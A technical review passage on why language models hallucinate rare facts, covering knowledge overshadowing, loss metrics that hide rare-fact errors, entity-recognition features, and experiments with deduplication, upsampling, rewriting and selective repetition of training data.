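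This threshold and the learnability threshold of Chang and colleagues both imply that some facts are too rare to learn however long training lasts. Theirs arises because the model forgets the fact between exposures, whereas this one arises because the model's limited capacity is more useful for other data. The biographies that the 70-million-weight model failed to learn appeared about once every 170 million tokens, hundreds of times more often than the forgetting threshold for the seven-billion-weight OLMo model would require. Small models may forget faster, but forgetting between exposures seems unlikely to fully explain the failure.

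This shortage of space is a form of scarcity rather than competition, because the fact is crowded out by the rest of the corpus, not by one particular rival.

### Why the average loss hides rare facts

In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (November 2026), Lu and Zhang trained a model with 42.5 million weights on a billion tokens of web text mixed with biographies of 20,000 people. They divided the people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

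They then compared ordinary 16-bit training with training in a four-bit format:

| | Biographies only | Biographies in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss with four-bit training | 0.5% | 2% |
| Exposures needed for the same recall | 1.32 times as many | 1.52 times as many |
| The same, with both models answering in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.26 times as many | 1.30 times as many |

The last row is lower because part of the difference comes from answering in four-bit arithmetic, not from training in it. Rounding to four bits adds errors to each exposure's weight updates. When the researchers trained in 16-bit arithmetic and added random noise of the same size and shape as these errors to the backward pass, which computes the updates, the model needed about as many extra exposures as when they used four-bit arithmetic for the backward pass alone.

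A developer watching the loss would see little sign of this. In the biography-only runs, the validation text (held back to measure the loss) mentions people in proportion to their exposures, just as the training text does. Facts seen 256 times are a ninth of all facts but account for half of the fact tokens in that text, while the third of facts seen one to four times account for only 1.4%.

Four-bit training raised the loss on these rare facts by 0.67 to 0.85, which is large for a loss measured as negative log probability. It raised the loss on facts seen 32 times or more by at most 0.07. The average increase is 0.32 when all facts are weighted equally, but only 0.04 when they are weighted by frequency. Including ordinary words such as "was born in", which both models predict well, lowers the average further. In the web-text runs, the validation text contained none of the invented people,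 so validation loss couldn't measure how well the model had learned them.

Developers who judge improvements by loss can therefore overestimate them. In the biography-only runs, an adaptation of Nvidia's published four-bit training method closed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the gap in exposures. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training did not help with rare facts that the model had seen only before the switch.

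### A fixed budget of exposures

More skew sometimes increases the number of facts a model learns and sometimes reduces it. To see why, suppose there are 1,000 facts and a model learns a fact only after seeing it at least 50 times (these numbers are invented).

| Total exposures | Even split | Skewed split |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 for each fact: none learned | 82 each for 100 facts, 2 each for the other 900: 100 learned |
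| 100,000 | 100 for each fact: all 1,000 learned | 820 each for 100 facts, 20 each for the other 900: 100 learned |

With the smaller budget, the model learns nothing from an even split but learns 100 facts from a skewed one. With the larger budget, the skewed split keeps repeating facts that the model already knows while 900 others stay below 50 exposures. No fact appears exactly once in any of the four cases, so the singleton rate is zero even where the model learns nothing.

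Real learning is more gradual than this, but Gu and colleagues found the same effect as in the top row. A model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies in any of the mixtures they tried, where biographies made up as much as 30% of the training text. When they deleted three quarters of the biographies at random and repeated the rest more often, accuracy rose to 23.5%. If that figure counts everyone in the original set, the model had learned almost everything about the people who remained. Keeping 56% of the biographies raised accuracy to 39.8%, but when they kept 62.5%, accuracy fell back to nearly zero because each person again appeared too rarely.

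### What small models leave uncertain

The number of exposures a model needs varies enormously between these experiments:

| Experiment | Weights | Other text | Exposures per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues | 44 million | None | About 11 | Half of the details correct |
| *What the Loss Curve Misses* | 42.5 million | Web pages | 8 or fewer | Facts rarely learned |
| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | Web pages | About 3,000 | Almost nothing learned |

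The two experiments with web pages nearly agree if exposures are measured per token of training text, although their results look contradictory at first. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, recall began to rise at ten exposures in a billion tokens, or one every 100 million tokens. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, it began to rise when biographies made up about 30% of the text, or one exposure per person every 110 million tokens. The match may be a coincidence, since the two models differ in size and length of training, but it suggests that a count such as "50 exposures" means little without the amount of other text.

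Nobody knows whether these thresholds apply to the largest models. If the relationship that Gu and colleagues measured held for larger models, a model 100 times larger would learn facts about 200 times rarer. That would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that leading models have stored most of the rare Wikipedia facts in their tests. But Gu and colleagues measured this relationship in small models, and Lu and Zhang tested no model with more than 97 million weights. Gu and colleagues also expect the thresholds to be less sharp in real text, where some facts are harder to learn than others.

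Invented biographies also leave out much of what makes real facts easier or harder to recall. Models can guess some real facts, so they may need fewer exposures to learn them than to learn random details. None of these experiments deliberately made recall harder by giving a rarely mentioned person nearly the same name as a famous person born elsewhere. They show that too few exposures can prevent a model from learning a fact, but they don't test whether a more common competing fact can displace one the model has learned.

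## Why the false answer is often a more common one

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it often gives a more common answer of the same kind, such as a better-known author. This could be due to scarcity, where the model saw the rare fact too few times to learn it, or competition, where the more common answer overrides it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have trained models on deliberately conflicting facts and examined the probabilities and internal activity behind wrong answers.

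### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, described errors in which a model ignores part of a question because a common association fits the rest. For example, they asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. If a question combines two conditions, A and B, then A overshadows B when the model's output y satisfies

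p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

Here A is "AI scientist" and B is "female". Adding B barely changes the probabilities, so the model answers as if B were missing.

The researchers searched OLMo's training corpus and counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. Since they found no mentions of female AI scientists, this example can't show that a common fact displaced a rare one. Another of their examples is better evidence, because the corpus covers both the common and the rarer case. It mentions heterosexual marriages 15,446 times and homosexual ones 4,045 times, yet when asked for famous homosexual marriages, the model included Barack and Michelle Obama.

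Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned the idea into a measurement. They consider two sets of statements that share most of their wording. The larger set leads to a common answer and the smaller set to a rare one. Their relative hallucination rate is

R = p(common answer | question with the rare answer) / p(common answer | question with the common answer)

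The denominator accounts for models that haven't fully learned the common answer either. If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the questions where that answer is right and 45% of those where it is wrong, R is 45/90, or 50%.

### Frequency, wording and model size

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on invented facts and varied how many common statements there were for each rare one. In one task, the models had to say when an event happened, and the answers were randomly chosen future years. The relative hallucination rates were:

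| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Phi-2, 2.8 billion | 23.1% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 24.0% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 36.6% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |

The rare statements were in the training data, so missing facts can't explain these errors. The error rate also depends on which detail distinguishes the rare statement from the common one. When the only difference was the word "not", Llama 2's error rate was already 72.7% at 10:1.

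For the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which have no meaning a model could use to guess. They changed one factor at a time and fitted three formulas:

R = α log(P/P₀)  R = β log(L/L₀)  R = γ log(S/S₀)

P is the number of common statements per rare one, S is the model's size, and L is the length of the shared wording plus the distinguishing detail, divided by the length of the detail alone. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the detail is "singer" and the other six words are shared, so L is 7. The paper's example of a wrong answer to this prompt is Kim Jong Un.

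Under the first formula, each doubling of P adds the same number of percentage points. For models fine-tuned on ordinary language, the formulas predicted the rates with an average relative error of 8%. They can't hold indefinitely, because the rate can't exceed 100%. The 2024 results in the table also don't follow a straight line very closely. In four of the five models, going from 50:1 to 100:1 added more points than going from 25:1 to 50:1.

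The effect of L may explain some errors that have little to do with rare facts. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance of survival when a short question said that the cat placed in Schrödinger's box was already dead. When a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead", the model answered 50%, which is the answer to the famous version.

Zhang and colleagues interpret overshadowing as overgeneralisation, in which a model extends a common pattern to cases where it doesn't apply. In support, they derive an upper limit on a model's error on the common statements, a limit that falls as P and L rise. However, this limit does not directly constrain the model's error on the rare statements. A model could generalise well from the common statements and still learn the exceptions.

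### Finding and boosting the ignored detail

The definition suggests a way to detect overshadowing without knowing the right answer. Zhang and colleagues remove one part of the question at a time and check how much the model's predictions change. If removing "African" from a question about a famous African researcher in machine learning barely changes the predictions, the model was probably ignoring that word. In the 2024 study, this method predicted hallucinations with an F1 score of up to 82%, a measure that combines the share of hallucinations it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

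Their decoding method, CoDA, then favours answers that depend on the ignored detail. For each plausible next token y, it computes

score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without the detail)

In an invented example, a model gives Yoshua Bengio a probability of 0.40 without the word "African" and 0.30 with it. It gives an African researcher 0.001 without the word and 0.02 with it. Bengio scores −0.3 and the African researcher scores 3.0, so the method picks the African researcher.

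On a test that Zhang and colleagues built to produce overshadowing, CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 20.8% to 46.8%. On NQ-Swap, where the prompt includes a passage that has the right answer but contradicts what the model learned in training, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8%. That gain shows that CoDA makes models rely more on the prompt, but it is weak evidence of better recall of rare facts. The subtraction can only promote an answer that already has some probability, so it can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

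### Overshadowing can be temporary

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models overshadow more, which seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more rare references. Part of the evidence for the size effect is weak because it compares models from different families. Llama 2 and Mistral are the same size, but their rates at 100:1 in the table differ by 11 points. Within the Pythia family, the average rate in the 2024 tests on random tokens was 77.3% for the model with 160 million weights and 82.1% for the one with 2.8 billion, but at 100:1 the larger model's rate was slightly lower.

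Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked the relative rate while training Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on groups of random token sequences. In each group, 5, 25 or 100 sequences led to one answer and a single exception led to another. The rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models began overshadowing sooner but also recovered faster.

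Huang and colleagues explain this pattern by what makes up the training loss. At first, most of the loss comes from the common sequences, so training mainly fits those, and the model applies their answer to everything. Once the model has learned them, the exceptions make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's answers to them. Higher ratios led to faster recovery in this experiment because the researchers kept the total amount of data fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer exceptions to learn.

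A larger model can therefore look worse than a smaller one early in training and better later on. Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained their models to convergence, which is hard to reconcile with a rate that eventually falls to zero. Perhaps the average loss had levelled off even though the models had not yet learned the exceptions, since rare facts barely affect it.

The two claims about size also rest on different measurements. Smith and colleagues measured how often models get real references right, whereas R measures how often a common answer replaces a rare one in data designed to make them conflict. Suppose a small model answers 10 of 100 rare questions correctly and gives the common, wrong answer to 30, while a large model answers 40 correctly and gives the common, wrong answer to 40. The large model gets more rare facts right but also makes more errors of this kind.

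The model recovered only after repeated passes through the same data, each of which included every exception again. Web text may mention a rare fact only a few times, so pretraining can end before the model recovers. Overshadowing in this experiment lasted only until the model had trained on the exceptions enough times, so it is hard to separate from the effect of their scarcity.

Huang and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the individual units of a model's attention mechanism. As overshadowing faded, heads appeared that gave more than 20% of their attention to the token distinguishing the exception from the common case. An even spread across the prompt's five tokens would give it 20%. In a fine-tuned model with 410 million weights, Huang and colleagues removed connections that didn't help distinguish the two cases. This restored the right answer in examples they tested, but the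 method has to find a new set of connections for each question, and they haven't yet evaluated it systematically.

### Does imbalance teach a model to ignore the subject?

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that imbalance makes models take a shortcut. They consider two fact triples with the same relation, one of which appears hundreds of times as often as the other. Training should teach the model P(object | subject, relation), but they argue that the model instead learns P(object | relation) and so gives the common object regardless of the subject. In their example, the statement that Brand A shoes are red appears in a corpus 1,000 times more often than the statement that Brand B shoes are blue, and the model learns that shoes are red.

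The argument starts from the claim that training partly maximises a weighted sum of the two probabilities:

f₁ · P(object 1 | subject 1, relation) + f₂ · P(object 2 | subject 2, relation)

where f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies. But this sum is highest when both probabilities are 1, however unequal the frequencies. The same is true of the real training loss, which uses logarithms. A model with enough capacity and training would therefore learn both facts, and the formula alone doesn't produce the shortcut.

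What imbalance does change is the cost of the shortcut. Suppose the corpus mentions red Brand A shoes 1,000 times and blue Brand B shoes once. A model that ignores the brand does best by giving "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 and "blue" 1/1,001. Compared with a model that knows both facts, its extra loss in nats (units of the natural logarithm) is

1,000 × ln(1,001/1,000) + ln(1,001) ≈ 1.0 + 6.9 = 7.9

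or about 0.008 per mention. With other numbers of red shoes, the cost is:

| Red mentions | Blue mentions | Total cost of ignoring the brand | Cost per shoe mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7.9 | 0.008 |

As sentences about red shoes are added, the loss per mention falls steeply, so the model has little pressure to learn the exception. But the total loss rises, because a model that is surer of "red" is more wrong about the blue pair. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, another thousand sentences about red shoes hardly dilute the total loss. Scarcity is the main reason the pressure to learn about Brand B is low in such a corpus, since its shoes appear only once.

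The shortcut therefore needs some further condition:

- **Limited capacity.** A small model may leave so rare a fact unstored, as in the experiments that mixed biographies with web text. The red shoes then mainly determine which wrong answer the model gives.
- **Limited training.** Zucchet and colleagues found that models first learn which values are common for a relation and only later learn about individuals. A model that stops at the first stage behaves just as Liu and colleagues describe.
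- **Shared representations.** If the model represents the two brands in nearly the same way, every sentence about red Brand A shoes also makes "red" more likely for Brand B. The single blue sentence then has to counteract a thousand others.

The common fact itself makes the rare one harder to learn only when the two share representations. This is competition in the strict sense, and it should be strongest between similar subjects. An experiment could test for it by keeping the number of blue sentences fixed and varying how similar the two brands are.

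When scarcity leaves a model with no information about a subject, P(object | relation) is the best prediction available. Always choosing the most probable answer then exaggerates the imbalance. If 30% of the people in a corpus were born in the United States and no other country has a larger share, a model with no information about any individual will give the United States as everyone's birthplace.

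### The Yungay example

In one example, Liu and colleagues asked the model "What is Yungay the capital of?" and used beam search, which keeps the most probable candidate answers as it builds them token by token. The correct answer, "Yungay Province", came 29th among 50 candidates, with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³³. They conclude that the model has a latent memory of the fact but fails to prioritise it.

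A simpler explanation is that the model copied the name from the question and added "Province". Many capitals share a name with their province, so this is a sensible guess for a town the model has never read about. Asking the same question about an invented town would test this explanation. If the invented name followed by "Province" also ranked around 29th, the real answer's rank would not be evidence that the model remembered it.

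The reported probability is also strangely low. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, picking tokens at random, would produce any given six-token sequence with a probability of about 10⁻³¹. That is higher than the reported figure, and "Yungay Province" is probably shorter than six tokens. The figure would make more sense if it covered a longer output containing the phrase. Either way, it isn't evidence that the model associates Yungay with the right answer.

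When a model gets a rare fact wrong, the true answer often still ranks moderately high among its possible outputs. For questions that models answered wrongly but with near certainty, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) ranked the first token of the true answer among all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The median rank was 5 or 6 for common facts and between 16 and 42 for rare ones, and more than 34% of the rare answers fell outside the top 100. Even a rank of 42 in a vocabulary of many thousands is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact, because a model that can identify only that the answer is a city will rank the first tokens of many city names highly.

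### Answers a model can decode but doesn't give

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used stricter controls to test whether models that answer wrongly still encode the right answer. They gave 500 PopQA questions to each of eight models with one billion to eight billion parameters. When a model's top prediction for the first token of the answer was wrong, they checked whether the right answer was readable from its middle layers. They counted it as readable if its first token scored higher than those of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions about the same relation. If the right answer is a city, for example, the decoys are cities too, so a model that encodes only the type of answer shouldn't pass.

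They used three methods to read the middle layers:

| Method | Failures in which the right answer was readable |
|---|---|
| Applying the model's own output step to the middle layers | 23–42% |
| The same, after a fitted correction for each layer | 33–43% |
| A classifier trained to pick right answers | 27–31% |
| Control: a classifier trained on random labels | 10–15% |

The control result is consistent with the 11% expected by chance with eight decoys. The three methods often disagreed about which answers were readable, agreeing on only 10–16% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson do not equate readability with knowledge. A model could also choose the correct answer over the decoys by guessing, for example from a person's name.

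Ruscio and Thompson then edited the model's final internal state, just before it chooses a token. When they raised the support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers, it ranked first in 83–92% of failures. When they instead set the support for the wrong token to the level typical of the strongest wrong token in correct answers, the right token ranked first in only 3–8%. This suggests that weak support for the right answer is a bigger obstacle than strong support for one wrong answer, which fits scarcity better than competition. But the first edit depends on knowing the right answer, and they caution that it doesn't reveal the original cause of the error. Suppressing one wrong token may also move another into first place.

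Readable answers were no easier to recover. The first edit recovered them 7–16 percentage points less often than unreadable answers that had trailed by a similar margin, when the researchers read the layers with the model's own output step. Getting the first token right was often not enough, since a model pushed to begin with "San", for example, may still name the wrong city. The full answer was correct in only 31–38% of the edited cases.

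The clearest evidence of stored answers comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, such as with "Q:" in place of "Question:". Copying the internal state from the successful version into a late layer of the failing one restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. The fact was clearly available to these models, and the format determined whether they gave it. However, only 18 to 45 of the 500 questions searched per model showed this pattern, so these format changes explain only a small share of the errors.

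These results come from a corrected version of the study. A coding error had distorted the original measurements of the final layer. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their earlier conclusion that some models fail because the right answer is weak and others because the wrong one is strong.

### Is there a general preference for common answers?

Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether models just prefer common tokens. They averaged each model's final state over all the questions to remove what is specific to each one. This average state favoured the wrong token over the right one in 67–82% of failures, and the tokens it favoured tended to be frequent in ordinary text. But when they removed the part of the state most closely linked to frequency, the right token ranked first in only 2–5% of failures, compared with 1–2% for a random change of the same size. A general preference for common tokens seems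 to influence which wrong answer appears, but removing it rarely corrects the answer.

A wrong answer's fame doesn't always make errors more likely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists and measured fame by the length, views and external links of their Wikipedia pages. The models hallucinated less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, perhaps because they had learned enough about the famous scientist to rule that person out. The question named both candidates, so this result may not apply when a model has to produce a name itself.

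### Why a model answers at all

Whether a model declines a question it can't answer depends partly on an internal signal of whether it recognises the subject.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, to look for features active on only one group. One feature responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up player Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine". Results from made-up names probably apply to obscure real ones too, because Jung and Gonen found that models treat the two similarly.

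Ferrando and colleagues changed the strength of these features to test whether they affect the output. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question, even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly on average. The features came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that later training used a signal that pretraining had already produced.

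The same features also affect recall. The attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity attend more to its name when the entity is known. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities. A model that fails to recognise a name may therefore retrieve less of what it has stored about that entity.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active unless something suppresses it, such as recognising a well-known name like Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays chess.

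This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of its known-entity features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Familiarity with the name led Claude to answer, and its associations with the field led it to a well-known title. The error didn't require a similar name or a competing fact about Karpathy.

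Recognition signals are least useful for detecting errors about rare facts about famous subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on a model's associations with the subject from those that don't. In Llama 3 8B, the first kind occurred mainly with popular subjects, and the model's internal representation of the subject was about as strong as in correct answers. The second kind was more common with obscure subjects, whose representations were weaker. A detector that relies on familiarity may therefore miss a false claim about a celebrity, even if it catches an invented birthplace for an unknown clerk.

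## Trials of changing how often facts appear in the data

Data rebalancing means changing how often facts or sources appear in a model's training data. Developers can delete duplicate text, repeat sources that are rich in facts, drop some facts so that the model sees others more often, paraphrase documents, or repeat selected examples. Because a training run has a fixed number of tokens, each of these methods reduces how often the model sees some other text.

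### Removing duplicates

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) made the standard case for deduplication, the deletion of repeated text, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They built one tool that finds any string of at least 50 tokens shared by two documents, and another that finds nearly identical documents. In C4, the web corpus that Kandpal and colleagues later used, one 61-word sentence appeared 61,036 times. Models trained on the deduplicated text copied memorised passages about a tenth as often as models trained on the original, and predicted new text at least as well. Lee and colleagues did not test the models on factual questions.

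Deduplication detects repeated wording, so a fact that many people have stated in their own words keeps most of its exposures. But it can also match pages that share a template and state different facts, and deleting one of those pages can remove the only exposure to a rare fact. In English Wikipedia, most of the near-duplicates that Lee and colleagues saw were automatically generated pages, such as the results of sports games. One matched pair covered two different categories of the Hum Awards, a Pakistani television prize.

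Under a fixed budget, deduplication replaces the extra copies with other text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 30-billion-weight models on different versions of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 6.28 trillion tokens. Every model trained on 295 billion tokens. The strictest version removed near-identical documents and then kept one copy of each repeated passage, which left 800 billion tokens. If training samples each version evenly, a passage gets this many exposures on average:

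| Copies in the original corpus | Exposures without deduplication | Exposures with one copy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 0.37 |

Passages with more than about eight copies get fewer exposures, and the rest get more. But a fact stated in only one passage still gets less than one exposure on average, which is too few for a model to learn it reliably.

These are the scores on two sets of factual questions, along with the average over all eight of the tests that Wang and colleagues used:

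| Training text | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 25.9% | 78.8% | 51.9% |
| Near-identical documents removed | 27.7% | 77.9% | 51.5% |
| The same, then one copy of each passage kept | 24.3% | 77.4% | 52.1% |
| The same, then repeated strings removed within slices of the corpus | 28.7% | 78.1% | 52.8% |
| The same, then copies kept according to frequency and length | 28.1% | 78.9% | 52.9% |

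Keeping one copy of each passage gave the lowest score on both sets of factual questions, though its overall average was higher than the original corpus's. Chance differences between training runs could explain the small gaps on TriviaQA. The gap on Natural Questions is larger, possibly because the model saw facts fewer times. Another possible reason is that the matching software replaces numbers with a placeholder, so it treats two towns' pages with the same sentence about population as duplicates even when the populations differ.

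In the last row of the table, Wang and colleagues let the number of copies depend on C, how often a passage occurs, and L, its length in characters. For passages shorter than 512 characters:

copies kept = 1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up

The rule keeps 3 copies of a 256-character passage that occurs 5 times, 7 copies of one that occurs 33 times, and only 1 copy of one that occurs 200 times. It removes the largest share of the most copied passages because these are mostly menus, copyright notices and other boilerplate. Passages with a few copies are more often ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

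Other evidence suggests that removing too many duplicates can make models worse. FineWeb, the larger corpus behind FineWeb-Edu, is deduplicated by removing near-duplicates within each snapshot of the web. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that also removing duplicates across snapshots, using four different rules, produced consistently worse models.

It is also unclear whether the benefits extend to rare facts. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) compared models trained on equal amounts of raw and deduplicated medical text. Deduplication made the models better at spotting disease names in a passage, but the gain for rare diseases was too small to distinguish from zero. Because the task tested reading, the result provides little evidence about recall.

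### Repeating sources that are rich in facts

Upsampling means training on a chosen source more often than its size warrants. GPT-3's developers upsampled the high-quality parts of its training data, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022). Upsampling multiplies exposures to every fact in the source by the same factor. If a source names a country's capital in 2,000 passages and a village's mayor in one, five passes over the source give 10,000 exposures to the capital and five to the mayor.

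This helps with scarcity but leaves the ratio between the two facts unchanged. It might still help with competition, because overshadowing faded after enough passes over the same data in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which held the ratio constant.

Upsampling a source displaces general web text, but the amount displaced is small if the source is small. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's pretraining text, according to Gu and colleagues, so ten passes over it would take up less than 1%. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), from Apple, reports that a scarce source can be reused 15 to 20 times when mixed with plenty of other text. The best number of repetitions depends on the size of the source, the size of the model and the amount of training.

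Repeating text helps a model less than adding new text of the same kind. When *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaced unique text with repeats and kept the total number of tokens fixed, validation loss rose noticeably for Wikipedia, code and medical text. But a developer who has already used all of Wikipedia has no new Wikipedia text to add. Validation loss is also a poor measure of how well a model learns rare facts.

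### Fewer facts with more exposures each

Dropping part of a fact-rich source can increase the number of facts a model learns. Gu and colleagues' results with invented biographies, described earlier, also held for real ones. They took a partly trained model with 410 million weights and continued its pretraining on a mixture in which 10% of the text came from Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. When they deleted a random half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often to fill the same 10%, the model learned four times as many facts.

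Simply giving the biographies a larger share of the training data worked less well. When they made up 20% of it, the model began to lose what it had learned from other text, and Gu and colleagues stopped the run after 20 billion of the planned 32 billion tokens.

They also condensed each person's name, birth date and occupation into one compact line and mixed these lines into the biographies, keeping the total at 10% of the training text. When the lines added up to a tenth as many tokens as the biographies, the model learned about four times as many facts. At three tenths, it learned 20 times as many. A 20-fold increase is possible only if the model had learned at most 5% of the facts without the lines, so the multiple partly reflects a very low starting point. The lines also displaced some of the full biographies, so details missing from the lines, such as where someone studied, appeared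 about a quarter less often at the higher ratio.

In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model stores less than its capacity allows. The shortfall is larger when some facts appear much more often than others. Their method uses only the training loss to choose what to drop, limiting the number of facts and evening out how often the remaining ones appear. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million weights trained this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with ordinary training, matching a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on the full text.

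The model has no chance to learn the facts that the developer drops. Dropping facts helps small models most because they run out of room. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that large models have less need to save space, though they may still benefit from a more even distribution of facts.

### Rewriting documents in new words

A developer can also have a language model rewrite each document several times. Like upsampling, this repeats every fact in the source, but the wording changes each time. Varied wording helps models recall a fact in new contexts and, in some of the experiments described earlier, slowed forgetting.

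The Chinese developer Moonshot compared rewriting with repetition in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Its rewriting model restates passages in different styles and from different perspectives. It works through long documents in pieces, so that it doesn't leave anything out, and a separate check compares the meaning of each new passage with the original. Moonshot trained an early version of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, on three versions of the same material and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

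| Training text | Passes over the text | Correct on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiki text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Each fact appeared about ten times in training in all three cases, provided the rewriting preserved it. The total gain was 5.2 percentage points. Replacing the original with a single rewritten version, repeated ten times, produced 3.6 of these, which varied wording can't explain. Going from one rewritten version to ten added only 1.5 points.

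The rewritten text may have stated facts more plainly, for instance by using a person's name where the original had "he". The rewriting model may also have added facts from its own training data. A related method, in which a strong model writes questions and answers based on documents, improved scores on world knowledge. *RePro* (2025), a study of rewriting web text, suggests that much of this gain came from what the strong model had already learned. Moonshot's check on meaning makes such additions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

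*Kimi K2* reports only the share of correct answers, so the comparison can't show whether rewriting reduced false answers or abstentions. It also omits the score before the extra training, which would show how much ten plain repeats achieved. In the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each source at most twice. The finished model answered 31.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly, according to the model card *Kimi K2 Base*.

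In this comparison, rewritten text replaced only verbatim repeats. In a full training run, each extra version would also displace other text, and producing it takes computing time. A rewriting model can also introduce errors, and Moonshot lists factual accuracy as an unsolved problem for rewriting at scale. Rare facts are probably most at risk, because a model that has learned little about an obscure novelist may change the name to a famous novelist's, and the error would then enter the next model's training data.

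### Repeating selected examples

Miao and Kearns, whose tests of the singleton bound appeared in *PNAS* in February 2026, also tried to reduce hallucination by repeating a small share of the training examples, which they call selective upweighting. They tested this while fine-tuning existing models on 10,000 biographies of invented people, not during pretraining.

The best-known result is a 40% fall in hallucination. It comes from T5-Small, a model with about 60 million weights. Miao and Kearns trained it normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the biographies ten times each. The hallucination rate here covers biographies that the model writes without a prompt. The effect depended on the type of model and on when the repetition took place:

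| Model | Repeated early | Repeated late | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Little change | Fell by about 40% | Little change |
| T5-Large | Little change | Fell | Little change |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | Fell by 8–10% | Rose | Little change |

T5 has one network for reading its input and another for writing its output. GPT-2, like most current assistants, has a single network that predicts each token from those before it. The GPT-2 results are therefore more relevant, and in GPT-2 late repetition made hallucination worse.

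Miao and Kearns attribute the benefit to a shift in the model's confidence. Repeating some of the facts a model has learned well makes it overconfident about them, so it writes them more often and guesses less. Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements, of which 800 are well-learned facts and 200 are guesses, nearly all of them false. If repetition changes the split to 880 and 120, false statements fall by about 40%. The overconfidence also makes the model less calibrated, which lowers the minimum rate of false statements under Kalai and Vempala's bound.

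The model hasn't learned anything about the people it was guessing about. If a user asks for the birthday of one of them, the model still has to guess, because it can't write about someone else instead. Miao and Kearns measured this separately by giving the model a name and asking it to complete a fact. T5-Small's accuracy stayed roughly where it was before the repetition began, but kept improving without the repetition. The lower hallucination rate therefore came with somewhat lower recall than the model would otherwise have had.

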